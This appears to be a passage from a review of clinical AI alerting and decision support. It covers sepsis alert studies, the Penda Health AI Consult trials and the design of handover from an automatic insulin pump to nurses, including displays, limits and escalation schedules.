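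Boussina and colleagues compared in-hospital death rates among patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER went live. The rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, while a statistical model predicted that it would have risen to 11.4% without the system. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on that predicted rise. The prediction is reasonable, because the system went live in December and sepsis patients do worse in winter, but the study had no hospital without COMPOSER to check it against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

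More recent results are similar. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, 11 hospitals in New Jersey began sending alerts about patients at high risk of rapid decline, from any cause, straight to rapid response teams. These teams are critical-care staff who go to emergencies on ordinary wards. Staff activated them in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The researchers credit the combination of the alerts to the teams, staff training, and new alerts in the patient record.

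Randomised trials give a more mixed picture:

- HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) describes a trial led by Yaseen Arabi in Saudi Arabia, in which ward patients screened electronically were less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The wards, in five hospitals, switched from hidden to visible alerts in stages, according to Critical Care Reviews.
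- In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, staff got a page when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing part of the recommended treatment. They ordered the full set of steps for 29.6% of patients, against 21.1% without the page. Deaths were almost identical (8.4% and 8.3%), though with 1,377 patients the trial could have missed a difference of nearly three percentage points.
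- A Thai trial of a machine-learning alert, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from about 60% to 68%.

Alerts fairly consistently get patients treated sooner or more completely. They probably save some lives, but how many is very uncertain. The Saudi trial, which has the strongest evidence on deaths, used a short bedside checklist called qSOFA and no machine learning. This suggests that how staff respond to an alert may matter as much as how accurate the model is.

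### Design choices

A threshold that works in one hospital may be wrong for another. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold for Epic's sepsis score at 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch 60% of cases. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases, and 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. It makes sense for a hospital to run a new model silently for a few months and count the alerts each threshold would have produced. In San Diego's silent trial, doctors reviewed COMPOSER's output and the team adjusted the algorithm before any nurse saw an alert.

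An alert is useful only before staff have worked out the problem themselves. When Epic's model was right, it typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. COMPOSER's alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, unless sepsis treatment has already begun. This timing avoids interrupting a nurse who is busy with someone else, but it also delays the alert until someone opens the chart.

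Choosing who receives an alert also determines who is responsible for responding. In the Swedish departments, almost everyone said the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one doctor described alarms beeping for long periods because each person thought someone else should respond. San Diego chose to alert nurses, who open charts often, rather than emergency doctors, who may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. According to Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, one arrangement at Duke's hospitals notifies a rounding nurse, who reviews the chart and examines the patient before deciding whether to call a doctor or an emergency team.

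A nurse who filters alerts can make them much more credible to the doctor. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis alerts are right, and the nurse passes on 18 of those and 24 of the 80 false ones. The doctor then hears about 42 patients, 43% of whom have sepsis, but the nurse misses two cases and the review adds some delay. Sending alerts directly to a rapid response team, as the New Jersey hospitals did, avoids that delay, but false alarms then take up the time of scarcer staff. Direct alerts therefore make sense mainly for patients at the very highest risk.

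Alerts can be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert demands a response before the clinician can continue, or even blocks an order, while a passive one is a marker that staff see when they next look at a patient list. The right form depends on how soon someone has to act. Epic's model needed 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one at any point in the rest of the stay. Wong and colleagues suggest using the longer-term prediction to put patients on a watchlist. A prediction that is far too unreliable to justify interrupting staff can still help them decide which patients to see first on a round.

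Grouping means combining related signals into one message. A patient with falling blood pressure, a racing heart and a sepsis flag may set off three alerts with one cause. A single message would take less time to read and make the pattern easier to see. None of the sepsis trials described above tested grouping separately, though it seems sensible. Duke is tracking how much work repeated pages about the same patient create.

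Suppressing repeat alerts is risky because it can block useful ones. After a nurse replied to a COMPOSER alert, the system sent no more alerts about that patient for 8 hours if the nurse suspected no infection, and for 12 hours if the nurse was calling a doctor or treatment had started. Wong and colleagues calculated that an 8-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts from Epic's model, but most of the remaining ones would be false. Tuttle and colleagues measured how often the model ranks a patient about to develop sepsis above one who isn't, where 50% is chance. An 8-hour silence cut this from 62% to 53%, because early false alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

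That simulation may overstate the danger, because a nurse who examined the patient after the first alert may watch them more closely. The danger is greatest when someone dismissed the first alert within a few seconds. A better rule might be to alert again only when something changes, such as a new blood result or a sharp rise in the score, but it would need testing.

Finally, an alert can state a reason and an action. COMPOSER lists the main factors behind its score and lets the nurse message the doctor from the same window. Since explanations often make wrong advice more convincing, the reason should be a fact the nurse can check, such as a heart rate of 125 or a rising temperature. The action should be no stronger than the evidence supports. If four in five alerts are wrong, an alert can reasonably say "examine this patient now" but not "give two litres of fluid", as the dispute over Adam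 Hart's dialysis patient showed. Alerts in the paging trial could name a specific missing step because staff already suspected sepsis in those patients.

### Alerts about the AI itself

Most alerts concern the patient, but staff also need to know when the AI can't do its job. The patient may be unlike those it was trained on, data it needs may be missing, or it may have become less accurate over time. In the less automated version of Sujan and colleagues' Derby pump scenario, the pump alerts a nurse when the patient's record suggests that its usual protocol won't work, for example because of a steroid prescription or earlier resistance to insulin. This alert can arrive while the patient's blood sugar is still normal.

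COMPOSER has the most developed version of this idea. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER compares each new patient with those in its training data. If the patient is too unfamiliar, or the record looks wrong or incomplete, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. According to Boussina and colleagues, this reduces false alarms by 75%. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version, in which a language model checks patients whose scores are close to the threshold. It reads their clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it, which also reduces false alarms.

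These tests show that the label improves the alerts nurses get, but not how nurses respond to the label or whether they see it. COMPOSER's bedside alert appears only when the score is above the threshold, so a patient labeled indeterminate may look exactly like a low-risk one to nurses.

Missing data creates the same ambiguity. Epic advises against using its model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them beforehand. A hospital could mark such patients "not yet scored". FDA reports simulations of how missing inputs affect the accuracy of TREWS, but these don't test a warning to staff about missing data.

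Responding to falling performance is mainly the job of the hospital's technical team. The San Diego team tracks whether COMPOSER's inputs stay within their usual ranges, checks its sensitivity and positive predictive value biweekly, and retrains it if those measures fall too far. It had not needed retraining when the team published. Dutta and colleagues checked Epic's model week by week for a decline and found none over a period of less than six months. The plan that Bayesian Health submitted to FDA also includes telling users how the system is performing.

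Such checks can be slow to reveal a problem. COMPOSER produced about 110 alerts in two weeks. If 20% of them were right, the observed figure could range from about 12% to 28% by chance, so a real fall from 20% to 15% could easily go unnoticed for months. Changes in the inputs may show up sooner. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, the typical value will jump within a day.

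None of these projects measured whether clinicians make better decisions when an AI reports its own limits. Such reports are the same kind of message as technical alarms, which already made up 85% of all alarms in the Swedish figures, so there is reason to be careful about adding them as alarms. A nurse needs to be interrupted when the AI has stopped controlling a treatment, or when a missing sensor reading could harm the patient within minutes. For most other problems, a mark beside the patient's name would be enough, as long as it looks different from the mark for low risk.

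## A traffic-light alert system tested in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, uses a system called AI Consult to check clinicians' work before the patient leaves. The system uses both pop-ups and less intrusive marks. Penda and outside researchers have studied it from early design to a randomised trial, recording how clinicians responded to its alerts and how patients fared.

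Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

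### Advice on request

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, would have helped Njeri only if she had asked. Clinicians had to click a button in the patient's electronic record and choose what they wanted feedback on. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, but that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a lower figure, 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months of 2024. In the last of those months, use was 40.7% in one clinic and 80.6% in another.

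People mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, so a tool that responds only to requests will tend to miss the errors that clinicians make confidently. Njeri, for example, had no reason to ask about what looked like a cold.

Use of an optional tool can also fade. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of Shaked, which suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency doctors. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet use reportedly fell from 68% to 30% during the trial. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 10% chance eight hours later.

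Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also take on fewer new patients towards the end of a shift and so have less to ask about. They kept using the tool for some tasks, and were much more likely to open it for radiology consultations. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. That is hard to reconcile with the developers' claim, reported in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), that Shaked had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour, although admission time and total stay are different measures.

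### Three colours and a loop of pop-ups

Penda's second version, from January 2025, runs without a request. Each time a clinician finishes typing in a key field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green, for no concerns, appears as a tick.
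- Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a ringing bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red, for a safety-critical problem, appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. The colours rate the clinician's work, unlike the traffic light in the earlier trial with planted errors, which rated the AI's advice.

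Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Running the check at the end of each field gave clinicians the advice before they had committed to a plan, but only if they typed during the visit. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so Penda had to coach them to change that habit.

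The new trigger also caused a loop of repeated alerts. If a red alert about the main complaint arrived while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes. The software then checked the unfinished notes, found them incomplete and could produce another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the process again. Engineers found the loop in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

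Penda set the threshold for each colour through written instructions to the model, which define the colours and give examples. A record with no vital signs, for instance, should be red. Early instructions also produced red alerts when parts of the patient's history were missing. Those alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required staff to drastically change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule.

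The designers added the green tick late in the process because, without it, clinicians waited in case a yellow or red alert was coming. The tool also had to be fast so that clinicians weren't left waiting. It slowed down when many of them used it at once, so engineers reworked it until it answered in under three seconds on average.

### Fewer errors, after a slow start

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran without showing alerts, so the researchers knew which ones it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

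From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, by the raters' standard, fell from about 57% to about 49%, a useful gain that still left errors common.

The tool had much less effect in February, when clinicians had some training but no coaching. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could easily be chance. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda then sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with their colleagues', and respected peers gave weekly feedback. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.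 Coaching doesn't explain all of the improvement, because engineers fixed the slow software in the same period and red alerts had not always appeared before then.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software didn't yet log acknowledgements. In the group without the tool, the software ran without showing clinicians its alerts. A young adult with chest pain in that group died after it had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

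Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check came back red, before they had seen any alert in that visit, also fell from 45% to 35%. In the other group it stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that the alerts taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes, which would be encouraging given the worry that AI erodes skill. But clinicians may partly have learned what to type to avoid alerts, and only a period without the tool would show whether they had become better at treating patients.

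The same doubt applies to the fall in errors, because the physicians judged written records and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Errors in recording the history and examination fell the most, by 32%. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

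The ratings also show how much reassurance a green tick deserves.

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Red | 46% | 68% |

The colours distinguish better visits from worse ones, but a clinician who assumed that a green tick for treatment meant there were no problems with it would be wrong about one time in three.

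### The randomised trial

A more independent trial began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, Nature Medicine) describes this trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice but had no part in the research. Two of the researchers, however, hold stock options in Penda.

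The tool showed no clear effect on the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

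The raw and adjusted comparisons probably disagree because patients seen with and without the tool were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the patients analysed saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at the Pipeline clinic. If Zimmerman's patients tended to do worse for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is the better guide. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

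Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the clinicians' records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinicians were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever or to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a good plan in the notes may sometimes be the AI's plan rather than what the patient received.

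### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

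These figures suggest substantial under-reliance, mostly in cases where clinicians followed at least some of the advice. The reviewers found 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses involved partial or full compliance. If the reviewers accepted every case of full compliance, at least 84% of the partial responses were unjustified. A typical failure might be a clinician who stops an unnecessary antibiotic but doesn't order the recommended test.

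The pop-up requires clinicians to click before continuing, and most then took some action. But a single acknowledgement button doesn't show whether a clinician accepted one of three recommendations or all of them. Listing the recommendations separately, each with its own "done" or "not for this patient" option, might reduce partial responses, but it would add clicks to a visit that typically lasts 11 minutes.

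The case for letting clinicians refuse advice depends on how often they refuse bad advice, and most of the alerts they rejected were sound. Even if clinicians had completely rejected all 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, those would make up only 18% of the 232 rejections. Refusing would then have helped patients on balance only if the benefit of rejecting a bad alert was at least four and a half times the harm of rejecting a sound one. That is possible, because some sound advice makes little difference. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong.

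None of this means that Penda should make red alerts binding. Feeling controlled doesn't seem to be why clinicians neglected the advice. For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) gathered accounts of the first version from 42 Penda staff. According to Agweyu and colleagues' summary, clinical officers thought the tool aided their reasoning and left their autonomy intact. In the earlier study, coaching had also apparently helped to halve the rate of unresolved red alerts while clinicians kept the final say. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason clinicians didn't follow so much good advice.

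Ranking clinicians by unresolved red alerts, however, counts a correct refusal to follow an alert as a failure. One clinician complained in Korom and colleagues' survey that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. In that case, a clinician would drop in the ranking for rightly giving the injection and rise for switching to tablets. Penda could avoid this by having a senior colleague review a sample of the refusals and remove the justified ones from the count.

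### From better decisions to better outcomes

Even if AI Consult improves decisions, the trial would probably have missed the effect on patients. The researchers designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. If treatment errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. Many failures have other causes, such as an illness that gets worse despite good care, so the benefit is probably smaller. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

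Two features of the trial may have shrunk the difference further. It ran in the same network as the earlier study, so if the researchers formed new groups, many clinicians in the control group would have just spent 11 weeks learning from the tool. Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to the quality of their care. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be more satisfied if they get one, even when they don't need it. A tool that stopped such prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere, and could look harmful if judged by the number of further visits.

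### Physicians who saw the same patients

A study in Nigeria raises the possibility that decisions improve less than the records suggest. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient before comparing the two plans, without being told which was the revised one. The main sample had 660 patients, and the physicians' ratings cover about 450 of them.

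After seeing the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them give better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only about one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but the number of useless tests went up.

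For 59 patients, academic physicians also judged the plans from the written notes. They thought the feedback had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met those patients saw a drop of only about four points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to benefit from more treatment.

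Laboratory results gave the AI's feedback mixed support. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, of which one was positive, and 15 more for urinary infections, of which one was positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug, although the feedback was to confirm a positive result before treating.

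Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they were poor at choosing which ones. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the recommendations by whether they would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. The workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would move it closer and 34% of those that would move it further away. If the physicians' plans are a fair standard, the workers were only slightly more likely to reject bad advice than good advice, even though they had been trained to treat the feedback as possibly flawed.

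The Nigerian result makes the Kenyan red-alert review harder to interpret. Reviewers who rely on the record can't see everything the clinician saw, so some of the 716 "unjustified" responses may have been sensible. A clinical officer might skip a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, without recording why. But the two studies differ in ways that favour AI Consult. Its red alerts cover only the problems the model rates most serious, while the Nigerian model gave nearly four recommendations per patient on everything from prescriptions to general advice. The Nigerian workers were also writing plans that nobody would carry out, mostly for patients they would normally have referred to a physician.

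Part of the trouble in Kano was that the model had only the health worker's notes. When the researchers gave it the physician's description of the symptoms instead, the tests it recommended moved closer to the physician's choices, but its recommendations about medicines hardly improved. AI Consult also depends on what the clinician types. It could warn Njeri about the baby's heart because someone had measured his pulse and entered it.

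## Feedback displays and the handover of control

AI Consult advises a clinician who is already thinking about the patient, but an automatic insulin pump works while the nurse is busy with something else. The nurse therefore needs a display that makes it quick to catch up, and a safe way to take over when the pump can no longer control the patient's blood sugar.

### What the display should show

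A widely used model of such displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, which studies how soldiers supervise robots and drones. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define agent transparency as how well an interface helps a person understand what an autonomous system intends, how well it is performing, how it reasons and what it will do next. Their model has three levels, which roughly match Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

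- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints on it.
- Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, its chance of success and its uncertainty.

The table applies the model to a case from the Derby interviews. In this case, the pump has reached the top of its permitted range (4 mL of insulin solution an hour), and the patient's blood sugar is still 25 mmol/L after 15 minutes. The Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine's *Glycaemic control in critical illness* encourages a target of 7.5 to 10 mmol/L. The times and other details in the table are invented.

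| What the nurse needs | What the display shows at 02:15 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | Automatic mode, 4 mL an hour | 1 |
| Goal | Blood sugar of 7.5 to 10 | 1 |
| Reason | Blood sugar is 25 and not falling | 2 |
| Limit | 4 mL an hour is the permitted maximum | 2 |
| Recent history | Rate raised from 2 to 3 at 01:00 and to 4 at 02:00 | None |
| Next step | Rate stays at 4; nurse called at 02:30 if there is no fall | 1 |
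| Uncertainty | Blood sugar at 03:15 probably between 19 and 26 | 3 |

There is no separate level for recent history, though Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that operators should see it. Recent history matters a lot here, because a patient who reached 25 ten minutes ago needs a different response from one who has been at 25 all night.

People don't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough. They expect transparency to lower trust when a display shows that the system is unreliable. They also expect extra information to add to people's workload, and suggest limiting this by having the system calculate projections and by combining information in simple graphics.

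### Whether more information helps

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments that compared less and more transparent displays. About half had military settings, and none was clinical. More transparency often improved awareness and performance, and workload rose in only two experiments. The benefits were clearer when people judged a system's proposals or could step in and take control than when they only monitored the system, as a nurse with an automatic pump does for most of a shift.

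The experiments most relevant to a pump tested licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, Skraaning and Jamieson displayed the automatic controls' activity next to the equipment they controlled. Operators responded to faults faster and found the work less demanding. In a third experiment, one automatic system started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its past and current activities. Operators' awareness and workload were no different with these displays, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant.

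The operators may have watched the separate displays about the automation instead of the plant. If so, a hospital should show the insulin rate on the same chart as the blood sugar. But the third experiment also used a more autonomous system, so the separate displays may not have been the cause.

The reasons for a failure seem worth including in feedback. In one of the nuclear experiments, operators rated their own awareness higher when spoken feedback told them both what had failed and why. In another, feedback that covered only what had failed made no difference. Self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness, though.

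A more recent experiment found a clearer improvement in people's decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 simulated missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had reached its advice and how conditions would affect each plan. With this display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the task less demanding. In two earlier experiments by members of the same group, however, transparency helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. A transparent pump display might therefore do more to stop nurses interrupting a pump that is working correctly than to help them catch one that isn't.

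Explaining a system before anyone uses it may also help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that people doing a simulated ship-steering task followed an imperfect aid more and performed better when the instructions explained which facts it used. For the pump, telling staff during training, for example, that it has no record of steroids unless someone enters them could be as useful as adding another panel to the screen.

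### What intensive-care staff asked for

Clinical research has produced good evidence of what staff want from these displays. In *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System* (2025), Davidson, Ray and colleagues showed ten intensive-care clinicians in the southeastern United States a prototype early-warning display. The software uses patients' records and data from cameras, wearable devices and room sensors to score each patient's risk of deterioration and of delirium, an acute state of confusion.

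The clinicians wanted to see trends and changes more than the scores, because all patients in intensive care are at high risk. A patient whose score has risen from 40 to 60 may need a visit sooner than one whose score has fallen from 80 to 70. The clinicians also wanted to see which factors had raised a score, and to open more detail when they needed it.

They disagreed about how much guidance the software should give. Some wanted recommended actions, while others, especially the more experienced, preferred to see the main risk factors and decide for themselves. A display could satisfy both groups by showing recommendations only when the user clicks for them, but it is doubtful whether this would improve decisions. In the two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, letting people choose how much information to see did not make their use of automated advice more accurate.

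The clinicians generally expected to look at the scores and graphs only once a day. That might be enough for delirium, which staff can try to prevent over several days, but it would be too infrequent for an insulin pump that reaches its limit within an hour. Only one of the ten clinicians was a nurse, though, and bedside nurses would probably look more often. The study didn't measure decisions or outcomes, and several participants were already interested or involved in AI research.

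### What the US regulator recommends

The most detailed official advice on displays for automatic treatment is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment in response, including insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The advice isn't binding, and the FDA prefers to discuss the machine-learning parts of a device with each manufacturer.

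FDA recommends that the interface show:

- the device's current and past operating modes
- how much treatment it is giving now and has given before
- when it is close to a safe limit, for instance because the rate has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target
- when and why it has changed mode, and what the user needs to know to step in.

Showing staff how much treatment a machine is giving helps when the machine hides a patient's deterioration by compensating for it. The FDA warns that this compensation can also prevent the alarm that would have alerted staff.

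FDA describes a device that, when a sensor fails, continues treatment at a preset level and notifies the user. The interface should then show how much drug the device gave in automatic mode, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. This information would have been useful with the pumps in the Swiss insulin trial.

### When the pump should ask for help

When the Derby pump reached its maximum, it could exceed that limit, signal for help or stop. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, which draws on the same project, divides a handover into four decisions: when to hand over, to whom, what information to pass on, and how.

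The pump in York's example detects in advance that it will not be able to control the patient's blood sugar, and calls the nurse. It is hard to choose how long the pump should wait before calling. Suppose that 4 mL an hour should lower this patient's blood sugar by about 3 mmol/L an hour. After 15 minutes, it would have fallen by less than 1 mmol/L, which a small sensor error could hide. A call at 02:15 would therefore often bring a nurse to a patient who was already responding. It would also be earlier than current practice, since nurses usually manage these doses hourly, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

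But waiting until 04:00 could leave the patient at 25 for two hours, perhaps getting no insulin because the line is loose. It would be better to give quiet notice early and interrupt later. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* recommends soft limits, which the system may cross but which signal that a handover may be coming, and hard limits, which it must never cross. With a soft limit of 3 mL an hour, the pump could show a mark on the display at 01:00, then sound an alarm at 02:30 if 4 mL an hour still wasn't working.

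### Why it shouldn't exceed the limit

A reading that stays at 25 has at least three possible explanations. The patient may have become resistant to insulin because of illness or a steroid, the line may be loose, or the sensor may read too high. Raising the insulin rate would help only with resistance. If the line were loose, the increase would have no effect until someone reconnected the line, and the patient would then suddenly get the higher dose.

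A faulty sensor is the most dangerous possibility. Suppose the patient's real blood sugar is 8 mmol/L, and each 4 mL an hour lowers it by 3 mmol/L an hour. It would fall to 4 mmol/L, about where hypoglycaemia begins, in 80 minutes at the current rate of 4 mL an hour, but in 40 minutes at 8 mL an hour. A bedside blood test would reveal the error in a minute or two, which is a strong reason to call a nurse before raising the rate.

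Stopping the insulin would protect the patient if the sensor was faulty, but would harm them if the reading of 25 was correct. York's guidance uses the term "transfer state" for the period before someone takes over. It lists three options for the system during this time: keep adjusting treatment, hold it steady, or return to the last output known to be safe.

For this pump, a mixture seems best. The pump could stay at 4 mL an hour but lower the rate if the blood sugar began to fall, so that a patient who started responding wouldn't get too much. That doesn't protect against a sensor stuck at 25, so the transfer state also needs a time limit. If the limit were 30 minutes, the blood sugar of the patient with a real reading of 8 would fall only to 6.5.

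### If nobody answers

Repeating an alarm doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond. Patient Safety Learning describes the case of Stephen, a 45-year-old cancer patient in hospital whose infusion pump stopped delivering his pain relief. He went without it for six hours despite eight warnings. His pump had no AI, but an AI pump that only repeated its alarm at the bedside could fail in the same way.

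An unanswered request should therefore go to someone else. This constructed schedule shows how that might work.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | Rate reaches the soft limit of 3 mL an hour, and a mark appears on the display |
| 02:00 | Rate reaches the hard limit of 4 mL an hour |
| 02:30 | Blood sugar is still 25, so the pump sounds an alarm and alerts the patient's nurse |
| 02:35 | With no answer, the alert also goes to the nurse in charge |
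| 02:45 | With no answer, it also goes to the doctor on call |
| 03:00 | The transfer state ends, and the pump drops to 2 mL an hour while the alarm continues |

Clinicians would have to decide on the drop at 03:00 in advance. It gives a resistant patient too little insulin, but it slows the fall towards hypoglycaemia if the sensor is wrong.

The patient's nurse is the right person to call first, because the nurse can check the line and the sensor. But the nurse may not have the authority to raise the maximum, so the hospital must also decide which doctor can do so. One question in York's guidance is whether the AI should have the same authority as a clinician or less. If the pump could exceed a limit that the nurse couldn't, the nurse would be supervising a machine with more authority than they have.

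The nurse may also be better than the software at getting a doctor's attention. A physician assistant in the study by Davidson and colleagues described losing track of numbers among the many chart alerts, but thinking twice when a nurse raised a concern in person.

### What the nurse finds on arrival

Suppose the nurse reaches the bed at 02:33. In York's example, the nurse can review the reason for the alert, the insulin treatment history and the pump's projection. Under the FDA's advice, the display would also show the amount already given, here 6 mL over the two hours to 02:30.

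The display could then list three checks, starting with the quickest: look at the line, test a drop of blood, and find out whether the patient has had a steroid. A list is probably safer than one suggested cause, which the nurse might accept too readily. The nurse finds the line intact, gets a blood reading of 24.6, and sees on the drug chart that the patient had a steroid at midnight. The nurse calls the doctor, who raises the maximum to 6 mL an hour and asks for another blood test in 30 minutes.

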